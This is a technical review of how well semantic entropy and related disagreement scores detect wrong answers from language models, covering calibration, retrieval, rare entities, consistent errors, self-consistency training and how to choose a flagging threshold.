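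A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to the meanings of answers. They sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning and call the share in the largest group the semantic confidence. If a model is semantically calibrated, the largest group's answer is right for, for example, 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 70%.

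Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts tokens, not meanings, so semantic calibration needs an explanation. Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of its leading answer until its confidence is 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss.

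The rest of their argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that pretraining produces any improvement that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if, before the model writes its first word, its internal state encodes how likely it is to end up giving each answer. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes many steps of reasoning.

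Even perfect calibration would not guarantee a useful score. If a model gave its leading answer in 60% of samples on every question, and was right on 60% of the questions, it would be calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC would be 0.5. Perfect calibration does rule out consistent errors, because the model would always be right when it put all its probability on one answer. The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

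### Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models ranged from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, and the questions covered mathematics, trivia and facts chosen to be difficult. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. So a small base model gets more questions wrong than a large one, but its samples disagree about as much as its accuracy warrants.

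Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, meaning their samples agreed more often than their accuracy justified. In the clearest comparison, the base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, while DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another.

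The paper's abstract attributes the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning. DPO, however, trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The evidence on reinforcement learning itself comes from finished instruction-tuned models, which differ from their base versions in several ways at once.

Overconfidence may distort the entropy scores more than the ranking of questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback were miscalibrated on several tests, but that a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected this. If post-training acts like a lower temperature, many questions keep their order but more of them tie at zero entropy. For a base model that splits 0.7 to 0.3 between two answers, halving the temperature would raise the chance that ten samples all agree from about 3% to 19%.

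Post-training can also make a model's answers agree when a prompt has no correct answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) examines open prompts such as "Think of a food". A base model would probably spread its answers over many foods, but post-trained models tend to commit to one before producing the first token, which lowers semantic entropy.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on math problems. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its margin over the others was often small. If six of ten solutions reach the right number and the other four reach four different wrong ones, the semantic entropy is 1.23, even though a majority vote would be correct. This disagreement comes from mistakes in the reasoning, not from missing facts. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems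 but overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition problems.

To test their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They used grade-school math problems and tested Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes with all three answer styles. The better the add-on predicted the distribution, the better calibrated the model was, which supports the idea that calibration depends on whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Most models people use today have had post-training, and many reason at length, so the argument gives little assurance that their guesses will vary across samples.

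The same doubt applies to comparisons between models of different sizes. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty on every score they tested that requires access to the model's internals. Larger models do know more, but their lower scores could also come from greater overconfidence.

### Supplying or withholding the answer

The most direct experiment asks the same questions with and without the answer in the prompt. When Kossen and colleagues added passages to test their probes, Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. They published only averages, but these limit how much the two groups' scores can overlap. With ten samples, the score lies between 0 and 2.30, so at most 27% of the questions with a passage can have scored 1.84 or more, and at most 26% of those without one can have scored 0.50 or less.

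Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, add the control with irrelevant passages that this test lacked. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. The researchers took 3,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1. The table gives the average scores:

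| Document in the prompt | Llama-2-7B-chat, semantic entropy | Llama-2-7B-chat, EigV | Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | Mistral-7B, EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 4.25 | 5.66 | 4.18 |
| Irrelevant | 4.37 | 2.28 | 3.73 | 1.08 |
| Found by a retriever (Contriever) | 3.30 | 1.31 | 3.53 | 1.17 |
| Relevant, chosen by hand | 3.19 | 1.17 | 3.26 | 1.08 |

These semantic entropies come from the 2023 formula, which does not rescale the cluster probabilities, so they can exceed 2.30 and do not fall to 0 when all the answers agree. They are therefore not comparable with Kossen and colleagues' figures. EigV is easier to interpret because it roughly counts distinct meanings, from 1 if all ten answers mean the same to 10 if they have nothing in common. A relevant document reduced it from about four to about one.

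For Mistral, however, an irrelevant document had the same effect on EigV as a relevant one. Irrelevant documents did not improve accuracy, so the greater agreement cannot be due to added knowledge. Mistral may often have replied that the document did not contain the answer, and such refusals would count as one meaning. Separating refusals from answers would test this explanation.

With Llama, the effect of an irrelevant document on semantic entropy depended on whether the answer changed. Semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on questions where the model kept its original answer. The average over all questions fell, so entropy must have fallen on questions where the document changed the answer.

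Irrelevant text can also increase uncertainty. *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a retriever had found. Accuracy and certainty both dropped sharply on two of three tasks, and neither changed on the third, which the model already did well. Here the irrelevant documents appeared alongside useful ones, whereas in the PopQA experiment they were the only documents in the prompt.

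### Wrong answers that come from the prompt

Supplying a document can lower the score even when the answer is wrong. Soudani and colleagues sorted the PopQA questions by how the document affected the answer. The table gives Llama's average semantic entropy with documents found by Contriever:

| Answer without the document | Answer with the document | Entropy without | Entropy with |
|---|---|---|---|
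| right | same answer | 3.79 | 3.16 |
| wrong | right | 5.09 | 3.01 |
| right | wrong | 4.19 | 3.41 |
| wrong | same answer | 4.10 | 3.38 |

With a document in the prompt, wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones, by 0.2 to 0.4. But their average was lower than that of the right answers the model gave without a document. Entropy scores from prompts with documents therefore cannot be compared with scores from prompts without them. The researchers marked answers by exact match, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently.

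Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how false retrieved documents affect a model's answers. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions with plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. Most questions had nearly all their answers right with the correct passage and nearly all wrong with the false one.

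Zhou and colleagues also looked at questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one. Its uncertainty stayed low on these questions, but their measure differs from a disagreement score. It takes the K highest raw token scores a₁, a₂ and so on, and computes

EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

If two tokens have raw scores of 10 and 8, EU is 0.10. If the scores are 20 and 18, EU is 0.05, although the token probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases. EU can therefore change even when the answers are no more or less likely to vary. Each answer's EU was also an average over its most confident tokens, which could hide uncertainty about a name or date.

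Fifteen wrong answers could also all be different. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% named the planted entity, 36.2% were wrong in another way and 4.3% were right. The overall share naming the planted entity is compatible with very different entropies. If the models always repeated the planted name on 60% of the questions, the entropy on those questions would be zero. If they instead repeated it in six of ten samples on every question and gave a different answer in each of the other four, the entropy would be 1.23.

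*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a sentence in the prompt becomes more probable in the output even if it is false, which could explain such repetition. With false statements in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one dataset fell from 79.4% to 22.4%.

Semantic entropy is therefore likely to be low when a model accepts a false passage, though these results do not measure it directly. A low score would accurately indicate that the prompt had determined the answer, but not that the answer was true.

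### Common and rare entities

Models usually learn less about an obscure person than about a famous one, so entity popularity is a convenient stand-in for knowledge. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, had Qwen3-14B write biographies of people whose popularity on Wikipedia varied. For each claim, a language model judged whether each of 20 further samples supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it. The claim's score is

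u = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

The average score was 0.48 for rare entities and 0.16 for common ones. The difference is large, but the two groups' scores may still overlap heavily. If every claim scored either 0 or 1, these averages would give an AUROC of only 0.66 for telling claims about rare entities from claims about common ones. Popularity also adds little once the score is known. In a test set balanced by uncertainty, the gap between rare and common entities disappeared.

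Zhang and colleagues may understate the rise in disagreement because they drop any claim that none of the 20 samples addresses. An invented prize that appears in only one biography would be dropped, and such details are probably more common in biographies of obscure people.

Five people checked 2,000 claims from all parts of the dataset. The share they judged wrong rose steadily with the score, from 5.8% in the lowest group to 87.6% in the highest. But 22.3% of the high-scoring claims were correct. An audit attributed about 89% of these to genuine disagreement between samples and the rest to labelling faults. Many of these claims may be lucky guesses, in which case the high score would still be a correct sign of missing knowledge.

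Two other results show the limits of popularity as a measure of knowledge. *TailNLG* (2026) reports higher perplexity for entities with few entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. But an uncommon name can have high perplexity just because its spelling is hard to predict. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three levels of popularity by their number of Wikidata statements. The share of known facts that GPT-5.4 recalled rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's share stayed between 6% and 8%. Sorting entities by popularity would therefore separate levels of knowledge in GPT-5.4 but barely in Llama 4 Scout.

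Popularity can also make guesses agree. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) groups models' answers to multiple-choice questions by the popularity of the chosen entity. Accuracy was 45% for the least popular choices and 3% for the most popular, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. When the right choice was "None of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular entity 34% of the time. Models can therefore default to a famous name, as they can to 1 January for an unknown birthday, which keeps the disagreement score low.

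These popularity measures all count entries or readers on public websites. A more direct test would count how often each fact appears in the training data, since a famous person's birthplace can be little known. Researchers could also add invented facts to the training text, each a set number of times, and then sample the model's answers about them. That would separate the effect of exposure from the difficulty of the question.

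### Invented entities and recent events

A model cannot recall an answer to a question about something that does not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with such questions, for example when or where a non-existent event took place, and also covers non-existent terms. It scores whether the model declines to answer or questions the premise, not whether its samples disagree, so a model that invents the same date every time would get the same result as one that invents a new date each time.

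*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a careful way to create such entities. A program learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names of cities, countries, drugs and diseases, and generates new names with the same patterns. The researchers then remove any that match entries in databases, word lists or web searches. They caution that the remaining names, though designed to be unfamiliar, may still appear in the training data.

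*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fictional cities, drugs and words from novels, films and games, many of which probably appeared in training data. A model may have learned where a fictional city lies in its story, so it can answer consistently about a place that does not exist. Semantic entropy should therefore be lower for well-known fictional entities than for newly invented ones. Both of these papers measure the stability of a model's beliefs, not the disagreement between its samples, so neither tests this prediction.

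The evidence on events after the training cutoff is also indirect. Ou and colleagues name recent events as a source of epistemic uncertainty, but all three question sets in their experiments are older than the models they tested. A cutoff experiment would also have to separate new facts from changed ones. A model has nothing to recall about a new fact, such as the winner of a later tournament, but it may have learned an outdated answer about a changed one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Qwen2.5-7B, which named Joe Biden as the US president. That answer was correct when the model was trained but is now out of date, and nothing in the training would make the answer vary.

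One sound test would ask two models with different training cutoffs the same questions about dated events. If missing knowledge raises disagreement, the disagreement score should rise at a different date for each model. If both scores rise at the same date, the later questions are probably just harder.

Kadavath and colleagues used a similar control for a different measure. They trained each model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Two models had about equal ability but different training data, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. This suggests that the predictions partly reflect a model's own knowledge, not only how hard a question is in general.

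### When "known" means answered correctly

Some experiments define knowledge by the model's own answers, which can make the result partly circular. If a question counts as known only when all ten sampled answers are correct, those answers must agree in meaning, so their semantic entropy is 0 apart from clustering errors. Computing the entropy from ten new samples reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because a model that has answered a question correctly ten times will probably give consistent answers again.

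Looser definitions have the same fault. Zhou and colleagues count a question as mostly correct if more than 60% of its 15 samples are right. At least ten samples then share one meaning, so the entropy is at most 1.17. A question on which the model is mostly wrong can have any entropy from 0 to 2.71. The two groups would therefore probably differ in entropy even if disagreement had no link to knowledge.

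The choice of rule also changes which questions count as known. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, sample five answers to each question. They count a model as able to solve a math problem if at least one answer is right, but require at least three right answers for multiple-choice science questions. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would count as able to solve it 83% of the time under the first rule and 16% under the second.

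Yang and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict these labels for Qwen3-4B on math problems. It reached a macro F1 of 0.75 out of 1, averaged across the solvable and unsolvable groups. The entropy and the labels both came from sampled answers, so this result shows that disagreement tracks how reliably a model succeeds, which is narrower than whether it has the knowledge it needs. Supplying a passage or inventing an entity avoids this circularity, because the researcher decides what counts as known before the model answers.

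### How suddenly the score rises

Entropy doesn't rise in proportion to the loss of knowledge. Suppose a model gives a learned answer with probability p and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong answers:

| Probability of the learned answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |

More than half of the rise in entropy occurs while the model still gives the learned answer at least 70% of the time. As that share falls from 30% to 10%, where the model no longer prefers the learned answer, entropy increases by only 0.15. The score therefore separates firm knowledge from weak knowledge better than it separates weak knowledge from none.

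Real scores may change more abruptly. Zhang and colleagues found that most claims had a contradiction rate near 0 or near 1. This could mean that the model either had a fact or lacked it. But some of the pattern may come from the formula, which excludes samples that do not mention a claim. If only one sample supports or contradicts the claim, the rate can only be 0 or 1.

Group averages cannot settle the question either, because the average of 0.48 for rare entities could mean that the samples contradict about half of the claims completely and the rest not at all, or that they partly contradict nearly every claim. Sampling answers about the same facts at regular intervals during training would show whether disagreement falls steadily or all at once as the model learns each fact.

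## Wrong answers that the model repeats

Suppose Olsen designed the bridge but all ten samples name Peeters. Semantic entropy is 0, SelfCheckGPT finds no sample that contradicts the main answer, and Kernel Language Entropy takes its lowest value. All three scores would be the same if the ten samples had correctly named Olsen. A better formula for measuring agreement cannot distinguish the two cases, because the samples agree equally well in both.

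### How common consistent errors are

Common misconceptions, false statements in the training data and faulty methods of reasoning can lead a model to repeat an error. Misleading text in the prompt can do the same, even when the model has learned the right answer.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Its figures imply that 44% of these answers from Qwen3-8B were wrong on a Chinese question set and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 23% and 14%. These percentages follow from the reported areas under the precision-recall curve, because semantic entropy is constant on such questions and the area for a constant score equals the share of right answers. Full agreement can therefore be weak evidence that an answer is right.

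Larger models also seem to repeat wrong answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

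These counts depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1 at temperature 1, then 15 samples all give the wrong answer 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, this rises to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call consistent would probably vary at temperature 1.

Post-training can also make a model's sampled answers agree more often. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers per TruthfulQA question. All ten had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. But the figure was only 5.5% for an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, so the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model. These percentages include correct answers as well as errors.

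### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge could not explain. They used TriviaQA and real Google searches, with base and instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Ask the question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, after three example questions. The model counts as knowing the answer if it is consistently right.
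2. Put extra text before the question, with one example question, and take the greedy answer.
3. If the answer is now wrong, measure how certain the model was.
4. Compare the certainty with a threshold.

The researchers used two kinds of extra text. In the "child" prompt, someone with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. The "Alice-Bob" prompt, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice is the smarter of the two, and Bob has to answer.

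Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that minimizes

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

The threshold was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural mix, in which right answers far outnumber wrong ones, the threshold was lower and more of the errors counted as certain.

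Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations lay above the threshold. These shares cover only hallucinations on questions that the model could answer, asked with deliberately altered prompts. On TriviaQA with the child prompt, for example, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 691 of the 19,607 questions it could answer. About 20% of these errors, or less than 1% of the questions, were above the threshold for token probability.

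"High certainty" also overstates how certain the model was in some of these errors, because the threshold in the Mistral example was a probability of only 0.5. Any imperfect detector also leaves some errors on the wrong side of its best threshold. If the certainty scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 would leave 24% of errors above that threshold.

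Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. Simhi and colleagues marked answers by matching them with a reference and then filtered out near-matches. Of the six examples they publish, at least two look right. One model gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, while the reference was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 remake, but the reference names the actress from the original series.

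### Whether the certain errors are noise

To test whether the certain errors were just noise, Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced them under the two prompts. They measured the overlap as the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either. The table gives the range over the six models and two question sets:

| Errors compared | Overlap between the two prompts |
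|---|---|
| Certain, by token probability | 18–36% |
| Random errors, same number | 3–13% |
| Least certain, same number | 10–29% |

The most certain errors overlapped clearly more than random errors would, so they are not just noise. However, the least certain errors also overlapped more than random ones. Much of the effect therefore comes from certainty being fairly stable for each question, and does not require a separate kind of error. The difference in overlap between the most and least certain errors was small for the base models and larger for the instruction-tuned ones. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, for example, the overlap was 36% for the most certain errors and 14% for the least certain.

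Hallucinations also had higher token probabilities after instruction tuning. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated. But if tuning also raises the probability of right answers, a higher threshold could still separate them from hallucinations.

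### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, released in October 2025, sorts hallucinations into four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

The researchers counted a model as having the knowledge if all six direct answers were right and as lacking it if none were. They left out questions with one to five right answers, which were less than 6% of the total. The "uninformed guess" category is loosely named, because it also includes false claims that the model has memorized.

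This time the researchers also used 56 prompts that were more natural, such as instructions to a "knowledgeable assistant" to be factually accurate. Across all prompt types, models gave wrong answers to 4 to 14% of the questions they could answer correctly. Even a request for truthful answers caused errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after such a request. With the natural prompts, the models' certainty was above the threshold in 9 to 43% of their errors on known questions.

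Setting a separate threshold for each model gives a fairer comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions. When certainty was measured by token probability, instruction tuning raised Mistral-7B's share of high-certainty errors from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA but lowered it from 39.6% to 28.7% on Google searches. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the share rose on both, from 11.2% to 22.8% on TriviaQA and from 20.0% to 31.2% on Google searches. For this model, at least, instruction tuning harmed semantic entropy more consistently than it harmed token probability.

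To check that the "known" errors involved knowledge, the researchers steered the models by adding to their activations a vector that points from wrong answers towards right ones. This corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known questions but only 5 to 7% on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification, although steering failed on most errors of both kinds. The altered prompts had one example question instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors.

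The model gives the right answer when asked directly, so changing or removing the extra text should change its answer and expose the error. If the model had memorized a falsehood, it would probably give the same wrong answer after that change.

### Other tools for consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues do not intend semantic entropy to detect errors that a model makes consistently, because these errors have different causes from the ones it targets. A user who sees a score of 0 therefore needs another tool to tell a consistent error from a correct answer.

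Tan and colleagues compared several candidates. They tested each one on two sets of answers, one containing only consistent errors alongside right answers and the other only errors that varied. The table averages their AUROCs over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which has science questions:

| Detector | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
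| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Token probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| P(True) | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other question set | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.828 | 0.922 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same question set | 0.807 | 0.909 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.864 | 0.937 |

Semantic entropy's failure here is almost inevitable, because a consistent error can at best tie with a right answer.

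Correctness probes did much better, even on unfamiliar questions, so hidden states contain some information about consistent errors. But Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of error. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture, in which consistent errors may be rare, could do worse. HACK partly addresses this problem by raising the share of confident errors on known questions to 65% of the training data. The resulting probe was better at catching these errors and outperformed existing methods by 1 to 5%.

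**A second model.** Different models often make different consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose λ on validation data. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 combined with the first, so nearly all the gain came from reading the answer with a larger model. A probe on the small Llama-3.2-3B reached only 0.813 alone but 0.845 combined with the first, so a second model can help even when its probe is no better than the first model's.

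HACK also found only a 9 to 16% overlap between two models' errors on questions that both could answer. Neither result covers widespread misconceptions. Different models probably learn these from similar text, so a second model is likely to help less with them.

**Semantic Energy.** Ma and colleagues use the model's raw token scores, or logits, whose overall level is lost when the model turns them into probabilities. They argue that this level is informative, because logits tend to be higher on material that the model has seen more of in training. The uncertainty of an answer in cluster C is

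U = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in sample s), summed over the samples s in C

where n is the total number of samples. Suppose every sample in the bridge example has an average logit of 20. The score is −20 if all ten name Olsen, −12 if six do and −2 if only one does, and lower values mean less uncertainty. If all ten agree but their average logit is 15, the score is −15, so it can separate two cases in which semantic entropy is 0.

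On questions where all samples had one meaning, Semantic Energy had an AUROC between 0.589 and 0.667, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy. Over all questions, it gained 3 to 6 points over semantic entropy. The signal is real but weak, and semantic entropy was the only baseline. Token probabilities would have been a better one, because they also vary when all the samples agree. In Liu's experiment on TruthfulQA, token entropy from a single answer had an AUROC of 0.603 on questions with one meaning cluster. Adding a constant to every logit also changes the energy without changing the model's answers, so a cut-off for one model doesn't apply to another.

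### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers train models on questions without reference answers by rewarding agreement between samples. If this teaches a model to repeat its mistakes, it will weaken every disagreement score. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to minimize semantic entropy. Each sample's reward is the fraction of samples that share its meaning.

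Suppose six samples name Olsen, three name Peeters and one names Ferri, but Peeters is right. Each answer's reward equals its share of the samples, so the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average over the ten samples is 0.46. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, which here means Olsen. If it continues until all ten samples name Olsen, semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to 0 and the accuracy of a single sample falls from 30% to 0. No later check can then select the right answer, because it no longer appears in the samples.

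*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer on a single question drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Rewarding variety can prevent this collapse, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that a reward for variety that treats all answers alike cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. In the paper's test on maths problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more right answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of a single sample.

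Even so, the training often works at first. Zhang and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, while semantic entropy fell steadily. To limit overconfidence, they left out questions with very high or very low entropy. That filter does not remove questions with moderate entropy where most of the model's answers are wrong, as in the bridge example.

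Longer training can reverse the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded the same model for matching the majority answer. When they trained it on a hard set of 17,398 maths problems, its accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward rose sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Semantic entropy over the final answers would be close to 0 for every question, so it would not help find errors.

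In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found a rise and then a collapse with every such reward they tried, though training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority-vote rewards succeeded only for models specialized in mathematics.

The closest evidence on whether agreement grows faster than accuracy comes from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same maths problems, once with majority votes as the reward and once with reference answers. With majority votes, the gap by which agreement exceeded accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. With reference answers, it stayed at 9 or 10.

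Results on separate test problems support the same conclusion. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single sample by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples by only 2.6. Training on reference answers raised these accuracies by 26.2 and 9.9 points, respectively. Most of the single-sample gain from majority-vote training therefore came from samples converging on answers the model already favoured.

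In the same experiment, training corrected more majority answers than it made wrong. Of 66 hard test problems on which the majority was wrong before training, 13 had a right majority afterwards, while only about three of the 68 that started with a right majority went wrong. Each update combines many problems, and Wilson and colleagues found that the effects of wrong votes mostly cancel out, while the effects of right votes add up. Changing 20% of the correctness labels at random did not change the direction of the expected update, but changing the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered the update's cosine similarity with the correct one to 0.29.

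Wilson and colleagues therefore expect self-generated rewards to perform worst where errors follow a common pattern, as with widespread misconceptions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards, including one that activates when right answers start to disappear from the votes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and it measures agreement and accuracy instead of how well semantic entropy detects errors. A direct test would be to train a model on its own majority votes and track semantic entropy's AUROC on factual questions, including common misconceptions. A falling AUROC would show that the training was turning varying errors into consistent ones faster than it was correcting them.

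## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

A disagreement score ranks answers from least to most doubtful. To act on it, a system needs a threshold above which it flags an answer and a rule for handling flagged answers. The right choices depend on how often the model is wrong and how harmful its errors are, neither of which AUROC measures.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. A stronger model gets only 40 wrong, and the detector flags the same percentages:

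| | 200 wrong answers | 40 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 28 |
| Right answers flagged | 200 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 41% | 10% |
| Accuracy on all answers | 80% | 96% |
| Accuracy on unflagged answers | 91% | 98% |

With the weaker model, withholding flagged answers raises accuracy from 80% to 91% on the 660 answers that remain, but the user loses 200 right answers and still sees 60 wrong ones. With the stronger model, nine flags in ten are false alarms. The detector is no worse, but the stronger model makes fewer errors and gives more right answers that can be flagged by mistake.

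Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with a withheld right answer. With the weaker model, refusal stops 140 errors and withholds 200 right answers, so it is worthwhile if an error does more than 1.4 times as much harm. With the stronger model, refusal stops 28 errors and withholds 240 right answers, so an error has to do at least 8.6 times as much harm.

With the stronger model, 41% of flags would be correct only if the detector flagged just 4% of right answers while still catching 70% of errors. Catching that many may also become harder, because larger models had a higher share of consistent errors in the tests by Tan and colleagues, and no threshold on disagreement can catch those. So as models improve, a flag is a better reason to take a small extra step, such as looking up a source, than to refuse to answer.

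### Choosing the threshold

A threshold should come from the kind of questions that the system will receive:

1. Collect questions from the intended use, and answer them with the same model, prompt and sampling settings as the finished system.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong and compute its score.
3. Decide how much a missed error costs compared with a withheld right answer.
4. For each possible threshold, add up the costs of missed errors and withheld right answers, and pick the threshold with the lowest total.
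5. Measure the results again on marked questions that played no part in the choice.

The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If it is wrong with probability p, a missed error costs M and a withheld right answer costs W, then withholding it is cheaper when

p > W / (W + M)

If giving a wrong answer is nine times as bad as withholding a right one, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Semantic entropy is not a probability of error. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which treats escalation as a decision problem, makes the same point about raw uncertainty scores and uses labelled cases to estimate how they relate to success. A simple way to estimate this relation is to group labelled answers into bands by score and calculate the share that is wrong in each band.

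Some organizations would rather set a maximum error rate than put a price on errors. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) chose the highest threshold that kept the error rate among answered calibration questions within the target. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. For Ministral-8B on BioASQ, using entropy scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. At stricter targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target.

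Ties at zero entropy can cause this. If 400 answers have a semantic entropy of 0 and 60 of them are wrong, even the strictest threshold leaves an error rate of 15% unless the system refuses every question. A correctness probe can separate the tied answers. Adding one generally brought error rates closer to their targets, though not reliably for semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest question set.

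Strict targets also require many marked answers. If five of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With 50 wrong out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 7%.

### When the questions or the model change

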